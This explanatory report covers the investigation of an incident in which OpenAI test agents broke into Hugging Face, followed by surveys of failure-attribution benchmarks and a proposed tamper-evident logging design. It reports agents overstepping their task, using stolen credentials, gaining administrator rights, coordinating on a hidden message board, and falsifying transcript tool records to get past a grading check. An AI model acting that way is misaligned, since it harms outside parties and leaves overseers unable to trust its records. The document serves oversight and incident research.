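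OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of these early signals could have led to an earlier response. It states that when the tests resumed, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board or understand the importance of the agents' communication. Responders had identified the board on 27 June, and some staff had interpreted the evidence correctly, but that knowledge did not reach the people who could have kept the tests from resuming. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

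Hugging Face had a milder version of the same problem. Several of its security tools produced signals during the intrusion, and an AI system connected them. According to ZenML, the system rated their severity too low and did not alert the on-call staff, which delayed the company's response. The agents had moved through its clusters over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day.

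OpenAI's remedies include a common minimum level of monitoring across its research systems and automated review of the models' reasoning. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company made the assessment after it knew what to look for. An earlier alert alone would not have been enough, since the staff who received the 27 June alert let the run continue. The new rule on pausing addresses that decision more directly than better detection does.

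These measures apply to OpenAI's own systems. The plan includes neither an identifier that would let outside companies recognise OpenAI's agents in their logs nor a standing arrangement for comparing those logs with OpenAI's.

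## The METR and Redwood investigation: outsiders working from OpenAI's records

OpenAI's transcripts were the best evidence of why its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let three outside researchers study some of them. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. It is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

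The researchers depended on OpenAI for every internal record they read, but they could check whether the transcripts were complete by comparing them with the messages the agents had sent one another. They found that most of the relevant transcripts were missing, and OpenAI then supplied a much larger set.

### What the agreement allowed

The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the ExploitGym test itself had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question to be included.

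The investigation did not cover questions such as how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. The researchers also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies, or check the claims in OpenAI's report, which they had not seen.

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. METR saw only one transcript from before OpenAI replaced its package server on 6 July. The agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure fell outside the period.

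The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and spoke with nine of its staff in some depth. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either.

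METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 at list prices. The researchers used this access mainly to analyse the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's safety filters interfered with the work, as other companies' filters had at Hugging Face, until OpenAI gave the researchers unfiltered access.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. Readers have to trust METR on this, but METR saw the material before OpenAI removed it.

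### How the evidence grew

The original plan was for a single visit of two days. The table shows what the researchers had on each visit.

| Visit | Transcripts | Messages between agents | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000 reconstructed entries, then the full set late on the last day | Too little time and too many doubts about completeness for firm conclusions |
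| 5–6 August | About 285 | Full set of 1.2 million entries | Most of the relevant transcripts were missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The same full set | Nearly complete for the main message board |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. METR checked how much this selection covered by drawing 100 random messages from the agents' board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three of those to an agent in its transcripts. OpenAI searched more closely and traced six.

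OpenAI then repeated the test with 2,000 random messages, about 300 of which clearly concerned the attack. It traced 25% of these to the 285 transcripts. The larger sample narrowed the plausible range for the true share to roughly 20% to 30%, from 16% to 68% when the estimate rested on six matches out of 15. The true share is probably a little higher than 25%, because the search missed some matches.

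On 3 August, METR had proposed a broader set of transcripts but was willing to continue without them if the report described the limitation. OpenAI chose to continue without them because assembling the data would take much more time. After the larger test, OpenAI invited the researchers back and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had.

OpenAI selected the new set with a simple search for all ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main message board. Of these, 1,074 came from the internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider can see what such a search would miss, for example an agent that attacked Hugging Face without ever using the board, but would find it much harder to judge what a list of intrusion signs leaves out.

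The fuller evidence corrected basic mistakes. For example, the researchers had thought "PHASEONE" in the messages referred to a phase of a large project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others.

### Joining the messages to the transcripts

The agents wrote to one another by creating folders in the package server's cache, a store of copied files, and naming each folder with the message. OpenAI copied this part of the cache on 20 July. The copy held about 20 million files and folders, of which 1.2 million had names beginning with "zz", the prefix the agents used for messages.

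Most of those entries were pieces of files, because a long file had to be split across hundreds or thousands of folder names. METR identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. It could decode 4,489 of the 5,855 files in its final count, or 77%. METR and an OpenAI researcher also checked a sample of the entries without the prefix and found no sign of deliberate communication.

A message on the board showed what an agent had written but gave little context, and the abbreviations were hard to follow. The corresponding transcript contained the tool call that created the folder and the reasoning that led to it, so the message text served as a correlation identifier. Once METR had matched the two records, it could see why an agent had sent a message, and often which other agents had read it and what they did next.

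The matching also helped establish which agent had written each message. Agents chose their own names on the board, and nothing prevented one from using another's. On 13 July an agent posted that it had accidentally impersonated another, and some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. METR found 19 agents with published keys and 429 signed messages, a tiny share of the traffic. For unsigned messages, the transcripts were the better evidence of authorship, and they showed that a name usually belonged to one agent.

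### Estimating when each action happened

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told METR that it could not recover the missing times with the time and computing power available, so METR estimated them.

Agents sometimes saw the real time while working, for example when they ran a command that displays the date. METR used these moments as fixed points and spaced the entries between them evenly. If an agent saw 14:00 and then, 40 entries later, 14:20, METR would date the tenth entry after the first reading to 14:05. This method assumes that every entry took the same amount of time, although one command might take a second and another ten minutes.

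METR checked the method by hiding a known time, estimating it from the times around it and comparing the two. In about 139,000 such tests, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the known time and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The tests covered only places with other known times nearby, where the method works best.

METR also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. METR's times were accurate to within a few seconds for the ten actions that were fixed points, and its estimates were accurate to within a few minutes for the ten that lay between fixed points. Twenty cases are too few to reveal rare large errors, and METR expects that some estimates near the beginning or end of a transcript are wrong by hours.

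The estimates are good enough to show that hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face on the morning of 11 July, but they are weaker evidence of which agent made a discovery first. In one case the method placed an action before the message board existed, and METR concluded that the time, the order of the transcript or the classification of the action was wrong.

### What a sample of 100 messages can show

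On the third visit, METR repeated its completeness test. It drew 100 random messages from 7 to 13 July, excluding pieces of files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that produced each one.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but the message came after the end of its transcript | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a reset had erased that part of its transcript | 2 |
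| Found the likely agent, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found the agent that probably wrote the script that sent the message | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

The rows add up to 101. They include seven messages for which METR found the agent but not the action, while METR's text counts six. One message may appear in two rows, because a script sent one of the three messages that came after the end of a transcript.

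METR concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. A sample of 100 leaves more uncertainty than this wording suggests. If *p* is the true share of messages whose author is in the dataset, the chance of finding at least 99 authors out of 100 is

100 × *p*⁹⁹ × (1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰⁰.

The lower end of a 95% confidence interval is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 2.5%, which is 94.6%.

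| What the dataset contains | Sample result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that wrote the message | 99 of 100 | 94.6% to 99.97% |
| The exact action as well | 93 of 100 | 86.1% to 97.1% |

The sample therefore fits METR's first conclusion but does not rule out a share slightly below 95%. If the sample result held across 63,000 messages, about 630 would have come from agents outside the dataset. At the lower limit, the number would be about 3,400. If the table's total is wrong because there were 92 exact matches instead of 93, the lower end of the second interval falls to 84.8%, which would change little.

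The intervals account only for sampling error. They don't account for mistakes the AI agent may have made in matching messages, and a false match would make the dataset look more complete than it was. Because the sample consists of messages, agents that wrote more carry more weight, and agents that read the board but never posted don't appear at all.

### Gaps in the records

Some of the activity is missing because an agent's container, the isolated environment it ran in, was reset to an earlier state. The reset erased the latest part of the transcript but left the agent's messages on the board. In its later reasoning, one agent referred to messages under its own name that it had no record of. Using a separate method, METR estimated that resets had removed 3% to 4% of the activity that occurred after agents found the board. It first calculated 7.5%, then lowered the figure for reasons that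 OpenAI removed from the report.

Other transcripts appear to stop too early. The three late messages in the sample came between half an hour and about three and a half hours after their transcripts ended. METR does not know how many transcripts end early.

Agents also communicated outside the main board, through other parts of the package server, an outside file service and datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the package server. METR found this consistent with what it had seen but did not investigate it closely. The sample of 100 cannot be used to check the estimate, because METR drew it from the main board.

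Agents may have altered the board before OpenAI copied it. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but found no successful attempt. But by 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that ran the package server, and METR had no transcripts from that period. METR considers material changes unlikely but cannot rule them out.

### Transcripts with false tool records

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained falsified records of tool calls, in which the recorded call or its result did not match what had run. Every case METR found was a small and obvious test. Many agents had tried to change earlier entries in their transcripts, but METR found none that had succeeded.

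Many ExploitGym tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, but the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers by other means. According to their reasoning in the transcripts, they altered the transcripts because they expected the grading program to read them and reject such answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. METR found no case in which an agent said it was altering a transcript to deceive a human reader.

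The count of 96 is a minimum because the AI classifier that produced it missed at least one case METR already knew about. A skilful falsification would also be harder to notice than a crude test. METR argues that successful large-scale tampering would probably have left some intermediate attempts, and it found none. This is reasonable, but only if the agents progressed gradually and the surviving records would show it.

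METR found altered results in transcripts OpenAI gave it, whereas OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that there was no effect on the logs OpenAI's graders and monitors read. The two statements may concern different logs. METR could not address the difference because it had not seen OpenAI's report.

An investigator can't assume that an unedited transcript correctly records what a tool did. A log kept by the tool's own system, beyond the agent's reach, would expose any mismatch. In a post of 6 October, *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, METR recommended that companies protect their monitoring and recording tools as carefully as other security-critical systems.

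### Analysts from the same model family as the suspects

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, with many running to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain roughly a billion words, which would take one person more than 30 working years to read at 250 words a minute. The researchers therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack.

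The researchers ran 12 searches over the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or considering whether to alert a human. For each stretch of transcript, an AI model listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents summarised the results, and the researchers read selected passages. The estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack came from one of these searches.

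Much of the evidence about motive also came from OpenAI's records. METR had its AI analysts examine 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They classified 97 as interested in the grading program and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. They judged the grading program to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR had no time to check these classifications in detail, but if they are right, Hugging Face was only partly correct to infer that the agents wanted the test solutions, and it could hardly have corrected that inference from its own logs.

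The AI analysts made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and METR did not have time to read all of it.

Their judgements could also be too generous. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and labelled the change as harmless. The AI analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second AI analyst to review the case, and that analyst suggested the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, given that other agents on the board had approved it.

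METR found no specific sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied in its analysis, but doubts it would have noticed if the model had. METR also warns that reading so many transcripts of agents helping one another might have made the model more inclined to protect them.

Smaller searches could also have missed uncommon behavior. METR used between 10 and 30 transcripts to check whether agents understood that the attack was outside their task, and found none that treated it as intended. If one transcript in ten had done so, a random sample of 30 would still contain none of them 4% of the time, and a sample of 10 would contain none 35% of the time.

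A second model from another developer might have caught some errors. Commenters on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, asked about this and noted that the report does not say whether other companies' models were allowed. OpenAI might have objected to sending its transcripts to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers would have avoided that problem, as GLM-5.2 did for Hugging Face.

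### Whether the investigation was independent

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI with inviting outsiders but object that the company under investigation chose both the investigators and the evidence. They argue that three people could not investigate the incident adequately in six days, and that the dates covered left out activity that began weeks earlier and continued afterwards. They also report that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it depended so heavily on AI analysis.

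One LessWrong reader argued that the report would not be considered independent in any other industry, since OpenAI could remove material from it and refuse future access to researchers whose findings it disliked. The reader wanted a system like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, that would legally require AI companies to cooperate after serious incidents. Another reader replied that OpenAI had twice invited the researchers back when the evidence was insufficient.

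METR had set out its own standard in July, the day before it reached the agreement. The left-hand column below follows the summary in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

| What METR considered necessary | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts, or environments in which to reconstruct the incident | Most transcripts for one week, many with small gaps |
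| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |

For the most thorough investigations, METR also recommended experiments that remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes, but it could not run these either. The access was enough to establish much of what the agents did and what reasons they gave, but not to explain why the models had developed this behaviour.

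METR's report responds to some of these concerns in a footnote. The researchers knew that a hostile report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. The admission shows that the pressure the critics describe was real, but not that it changed a finding. The researchers also openly discuss evidence that embarrasses OpenAI, such as the incomplete first selection.

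Money seems a smaller concern than access. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million over six months, so it could probably have afforded $400,000 of model use, but it could not have bought the transcripts.

The investigators also agreed with part of the criticism. Jackson and Ford quote Cotra as writing that the public should not have to rely on companies to invite investigators or share data voluntarily. In a personal account on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra calls the attack a major warning and possibly the last one.

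### Evaluators who are already inside

Since then, both Anthropic and OpenAI have given outside evaluators longer-term access. METR had already done some work of this kind. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee reported that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring during three weeks of testing.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff now have access similar to its own employees' access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

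In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

Evaluators who already have access could start sooner after an incident. In July, METR's researchers arrived 16 days after Hugging Face cut the agents off, and they spent much of their time finding out which records existed and how OpenAI had selected them. Evaluators who already knew the systems could ask for exact times and complete transcripts while staff still remembered the details.

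Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of examiners who work inside banks. Bank examiners answer to a regulator with legal powers, while METR's staff work under an agreement with the company they examine. At OpenAI, the agreed scope may also determine whether an assessor investigating a new incident can examine records that nobody thought to include.

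## Failure attribution tests: finding the component that went wrong

METR's AI analysts made errors in reading OpenAI's transcripts that the researchers did not notice for some time. Since 2025, several research groups have tested models on this kind of work, using failed runs whose cause is already known. The task, which they call failure attribution, is to identify the component and the step that caused the failure. In a 2026 test with complete logs, the best method named the right component in about two-thirds of failures and the exact step in one-third.

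### How researchers build a test

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first widely used benchmark. It contains 184 failed runs in which multi-agent systems, made up of several agents with different roles that take turns, worked on research questions. The runs came from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of these, and their logs have at most ten steps. People designed the other, Magentic-One, whose logs have up to 130 steps.

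Three experts labelled each failure with the agent most responsible and the decisive step, roughly the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. They discussed doubtful cases until they agreed and then checked one another's work. The labelling took 84 hours in total, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

A method receives one score for naming the right agent and another for naming the right step. With GPT-4o, the best method for naming agents scored 53.5%, and the best for naming steps scored 14.2%. Stronger reasoning models of the time did not consistently do better.

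In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) set models a different task, finding every error in a run. Their benchmark contains 148 OpenTelemetry traces from a research system and a software-repair agent, in which experts marked 841 errors. Each error has a location and a category, such as a formatting error or a poor choice of tool. The strictest score requires a model to match both. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18.3% on the research traces and 5% on the software traces. Three of the eight models could not process the full software traces, which averaged more than 600,000 tokens.

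Many of these errors did little harm. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions made up 42% of the total. A high score on TRAIL therefore shows that a model can find mistakes, but not that it can identify the one that caused the run to fail.

### Searching a single log

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of using a model to search a log for the cause of a failure. The simplest gives the model the whole log and asks which agent went wrong and at which step. This method identified the right agent most often, probably because the model could compare all the agents, but on the shorter logs it found the right step less often than random guessing would.

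The second approach reveals the log one step at a time and stops when the model reports a mistake. It had the best average score for identifying the mistaken step, but it can stop at a harmless error before reaching the decisive one. Halving is a compromise in which the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats the process on that half. A log of 128 steps takes seven decisions, but one wrong decision permanently discards the half that contains the mistake.

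Zhang and colleagues raised step accuracy on the Magentic-One logs from 7.9% to 12.3% by combining two methods. They first had a model name an agent from the whole log, then searched only that agent's steps. This used about 1.7 times as many tokens as the step-by-step search. Whole-log reading came within five steps of the right answer in 43% of these failures, and a near miss can also be useful to a human investigator.

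*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that judges each span separately and adds checks for problems involving several steps, such as repeated tool calls. On TRAIL, GPT-5.4 scored 61.6% on the research traces and 63.8% on the software traces with this method, compared with 14.6% and 1.4% when it read each trace in one go. The team works for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software. The score is the share of reported errors that match the experts' labels, so a tool that misses many errors can still do well.

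### Comparing runs that pass and fail

An investigator who can repeat a task has another option. *Spectrum-based* attribution compares the components that took part in failing runs with those that took part in successful ones. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) applied this technique from software testing to multi-agent systems and outperformed 12 other methods on Who&When. It uses its own formula, which considers both agents and their actions. The older Ochiai formula shows the principle more simply:

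score = *F* / √(*T* × (*F* + *P*))

Here, *F* is the number of failing runs that involved the component, *P* is the number of successful runs that involved it, and *T* is the total number of failing runs.

Suppose the employer in the recruitment example tests its agent 20 times on an applicant with a valid certificate. The agent wrongly rejects the applicant in eight runs and accepts them in the other 12. The host sometimes shortens a long result or retries a slow request, so the components that do this take part in only some of the runs.

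| Component | Failing runs (of 8) | Successful runs (of 12) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result shortener | 7 | 2 | 7 / √(8 × 9) = 0.82 |
| Database lookup | 8 | 12 | 8 / √(8 × 20) = 0.63 |
| Retry routine | 2 | 4 | 2 / √(8 × 6) = 0.29 |

The employer should examine the result shortener first. It cannot explain every failure, because one failing run did not use it. The score also shows only an association, since long results might cause the model to make errors whether or not the host shortens them.

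This method would not have found the vendor's false entry, because it counts only whether a component was active, regardless of whether its data was right. While the entry was wrong, every run that used it would have failed, and every component that took part in all the runs would have scored 1. After the vendor corrected it, the same components would have taken part in successful runs.

### Replaying a run with one change

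Replaying a run can test whether a suspected step affected the result. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, describes one system that does this, called DoVer. It selects a suspected step, rewrites the message, instruction or plan involved, reruns the later steps and checks whether the result changes. Another system, SymTrace, restores the recorded events up to the change, so that differences in earlier steps cannot affect the outcome.

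A successful replay is still weak evidence if the agent sometimes succeeds by chance. The tester should also rerun the original step several times unchanged and compare the success rates. Wang and colleagues point out that replay may be impractical when actions are irreversible or depend on outside services. The recruitment agent, for example, would need a test mail server to avoid sending the rejection letters again.

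*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much replay adds. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures with complete inputs, tool logs and settings, and working copies of the systems. An AI agent that searched these records named the right component in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. With replay, the scores rose to 66.7% and 33.3%, which means the agent found the right step in six more of the 220 failures.

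These scores also depended on knowing the correct answer to the original task. Without it, step accuracy with replay fell to 27.6%. Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One's runs, where accuracy was 8% for decisive steps in the first third of a run and 52% for those in the last third. An early planning error may have no visible effect until much later.

### Why some high scores are misleading

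Expert labels are expensive, so some newer benchmarks insert errors into runs and record where. One of them, Who&When Pro, adds an instruction to the prompt at one step to make the model go wrong. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined this benchmark and found that the inserted errors can leave clues that have little to do with the failure.

In two of the systems in that benchmark, a simple word classifier found 95% to 100% of the inserted errors. It scored each step separately, so it could not have checked whether a claim contradicted an earlier step. In one system, the agent's written reasoning also stopped after the inserted error, so a rule that always chose the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

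Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored almost 100%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when plausible reasoning was added to the later steps. Models without this training scored 56% to 59% but lost at most nine points, so their lower scores are better evidence of an ability to investigate.

The contrast between inserted and natural errors is also clear in AFTraj, a benchmark that contains both. The table shows how often each method found the first faulty turn.

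| Origin of the errors | Word classifier that reads one turn | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted | 65.7% | 48.1% | 63.9% |
| Natural | 20.0% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| Both together | 50.3% | 50.3% | 60.7% |

The classifier ties with GPT-4.1 overall only because about two-thirds of the errors are inserted. Task types also differ between the two groups, so the errors' origin may not explain the whole gap. *BLADE* (2026) avoided a more basic leak by removing data that revealed where Who&When Pro's errors were.

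High scores with newer models need the same caution. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested five models on artificial failures, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each found the exact origin in 97.2% of cases. On 218 natural failures from TraceElephant, the five models scored 9.6% to 24.3%. Zhu and Pu shortened each request to 3,000 characters, which may explain part of the drop.

### What counts as the cause

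The definition behind Who&When is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. For a run *r*, let *r*(*i*, *t*) be the same run after a correction to agent *i*'s mistake at step *t*. The mistake is decisive if

*Z*(*r*) = 1 and *Z*(*r*(*i*, *t*)) = 0.

If several mistakes meet this condition, the benchmark uses the earliest. The labellers judged from the log what would have happened in the corrected versions, without running them.

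The definition becomes unclear when two mistakes could each have caused the failure. Suppose the recruitment model misreads "pending" as "invalid" and later selects the wrong mailing list, and either mistake alone would send a qualified applicant a rejection letter. *ReCast* (2026) defines a decisive error by correcting one mistake and rerunning the system. If the other mistake recurs, the run still fails, so neither is decisive. Zhang and colleagues also correct the later actions, so under their definition the first mistake is decisive.

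When no single correction would fully repair a failure, *DCFA* (2026) selects the one that reduces the failure most. This could help if one mistake affected 30 applicants and another affected ten. It doesn't help when either mistake alone would have caused the same letters to be sent, because correcting only one wouldn't reduce the harm.

Chen and colleagues define the decisive step differently, as the point where failure becomes inevitable. If the model misreads a result and the agent responsible for checking it misses the error, they blame the checking agent. Under the Who&When definition, the decisive step would normally be the original mistake, since correcting it would also have saved the run. An employer might reasonably want to fix both the original mistake and the missed check.

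Some failures come from a mismatch between components. If the vendor writes 3 April as 03/04 and the model reads it as 4 March, a change on either side would fix the error. The earliest-step rule selects the vendor only because it acted first. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers study such handoffs directly instead of always assigning a failure to one agent or step.

A benchmark can allow several faulty components, as *POIROT* (2026) does, but then the choice of scoring measure matters. On Aegis, another such benchmark, Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When they required an exact match, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

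The choice of candidates can also exclude the real cause. *ReCast* considers only actions by a model. In the recruitment case, a method that follows this rule could attribute the failure to the model's reliance on the vendor's answer, but never to the clerk's false entry.

Experts often disagree even when they have the same log. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that anyone marked, 56.1% were marked by only one expert and 16.2% by all three. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, which leaves more room for disagreement than asking for one decisive step. But Chen and colleagues' labellers agreed less on steps (0.64) than on components (0.72), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected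 by chance.

In and colleagues therefore rank steps by how many experts marked them and score models on how closely they reproduce that ranking. Models did much better than chance, and combining models from different developers improved the results. This supports using several models to list suspect steps. But experts can agree and still be wrong, so it does not show that correcting the top-ranked step would have changed the outcome.

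### What missing records cost

In several tests, researchers have removed information from logs to see how much accuracy falls. Chen and colleagues removed the inputs to each step and the general information about the system, such as its design and the agents' settings.

| What the AI agent could read | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| No system information | 57% | 23% |
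| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The inputs mattered most for finding the step that went wrong. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of the Who&When failures can't be reliably attributed from logs that record only outputs. OpenClaw has a similar gap because it does not save the full text it sends to the model.

Zhu and Pu divided the log into seven kinds of information and removed them selectively. In their artificial failures, one component chooses a valid label for the wrong record, and a later component correctly looks up that label and changes the record. Similarly, the recruitment agent might pass on the check number of another batch of applicants, and the vendor's server would work properly but return the wrong people's results.

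| What the log contained | Exact origin found, range across five models |
|---|---|
| Everything | 40.3% to 100% |
| Everything except the chosen label | 0% |
| Everything except the links between labels and records | 9.0% to 66.0% |
| Everything except tool inputs, outputs and state changes | 81.2% to 100% |
| Only tool data, the final check and error status | 0% |

The result for the label partly reflects the test's design. Zhu and Pu built the failures in pairs that looked identical without the label, so even a perfect analyst could not have told them apart. The zero shows that the label is essential for this kind of fault, but it does not measure how often real investigations depend on distinguishing such pairs.

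A separate test used only the fields that fit general OpenTelemetry conventions. The models recognised almost every failed run but found the exact origin in at most 0.5% of cases. They nearly always named the later step where the damage appeared. In the recruitment case, that would mean blaming the step that marked the applicants as rejected. OpenTelemetry can carry more detail than this test included, but operators have to turn on message content recording.

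Zhu and Pu also tested whether models report that the evidence is insufficient. They used pairs of runs with different origins but identical visible logs, and instructed the models to report when they could not identify a single origin. No model named a single origin when the logs contained little information. When the logs looked more detailed, Claude Opus 5 still named one in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in every case.

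Telling the models to rule out alternatives first reduced the figures to zero for Claude Opus 5 and 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not change the results for DeepSeek or Qwen. The instruction also made GPT-5.6 Sol decline more often when the evidence was sufficient (34.0%, up from 24.3%). A confident answer may be a guess, so an investigator should check which record supports it.

Some logs can be missing without making the cause of a failure much harder to find. *DataTrace* (2026) removed the build and test log and the changelog from ten software cases but told the AI agents exactly which test had failed. GPT-5's accuracy in locating the cause barely changed, from 43% to 42%. In another test, where the description of the problem was also vague, accuracy fell sharply. A complaint that identifies the applicant, the certificate and the wrong result may therefore make up for some missing records.

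The value of a record also depends on the investigator's task. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) tested ways of linking related attacks across different agents. Making timestamps less precise did not affect the results because the method gave them no weight. Hiding prompts did reduce accuracy, especially in logs from the agents' own frameworks. For this purpose, the paper recommends keeping the order of tool calls and at least a minimal record of prompts.

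None of these experiments removes everything held by one company while leaving the other companies' records intact. The employer faces that situation if the background-check vendor refuses to share its logs. Wang and colleagues recommend removing different types of records to find the smallest set sufficient for each task. Removing one company's records at a time would show which missing records the employer could replace from its own transcript and which it would need from the vendor.

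## HANSARD and signed logs: records that cannot be changed unnoticed

Tests of failure attribution use logs that may be incomplete but are genuine. In a real investigation, the programs under suspicion have often written the log themselves, and when several companies run parts of an agent system, none of them holds the whole record. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for multi-agent systems that starts from these two problems.

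HANSARD and signed logs are designed with three adversaries in mind. An outside attacker may plant instructions in content that an agent reads. An agent may expect an investigation and produce misleading explanations. Someone who controls part of the logging system may omit, reorder or invent entries. Falsified records occur in practice, as METR found in OpenAI's transcripts.

HANSARD is a proposed design, and Sardianos and colleagues report no implementation or measurements. Other researchers have tested some of the techniques it relies on.

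### What HANSARD records

Before the system starts, its operator signs and publishes a readiness profile. The profile lists the channels the system records, the known channels it doesn't record, the alarm thresholds and the retention periods. An investigator can later use the profile to tell whether evidence has gone missing or nobody planned to collect it.

Programs called witnesses record model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and task delegation. They run outside the agents' control and keep their signing keys in protected hardware. Each witness numbers the entries for every channel, links them in a hash chain and regularly publishes a short fingerprint of its log.

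HANSARD turns these entries into a graph of what influenced what. In the recruitment case, the graph could link the vendor's result to a model call, and that call to a rejection letter. The witness labels the source of each piece of text, and the agent cannot change the label. The graph includes an agent's account of its own reasoning but does not link it causally to any action, because such accounts are unreliable.

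The graph grows while the system runs, so it can also trigger alarms, for example when an entry number is missing. An alarm can pause an action until a person approves it. After an incident, investigators replay the run with selected agents removed, using stored tool responses, model versions and random seeds. When exact replay is impossible, they estimate probabilities from repeated runs.

### Harm spread over interchangeable agents

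Suppose the recruitment host runs three identical screening agents, A, B and C, and A rejects a qualified applicant. Without A, the host would have passed the application to B or C, which would have made the same mistake. An investigator who asks of each agent whether the harm would have happened without it would clear all three. Sardianos and colleagues call the deliberate use of this effect "attribution laundering".

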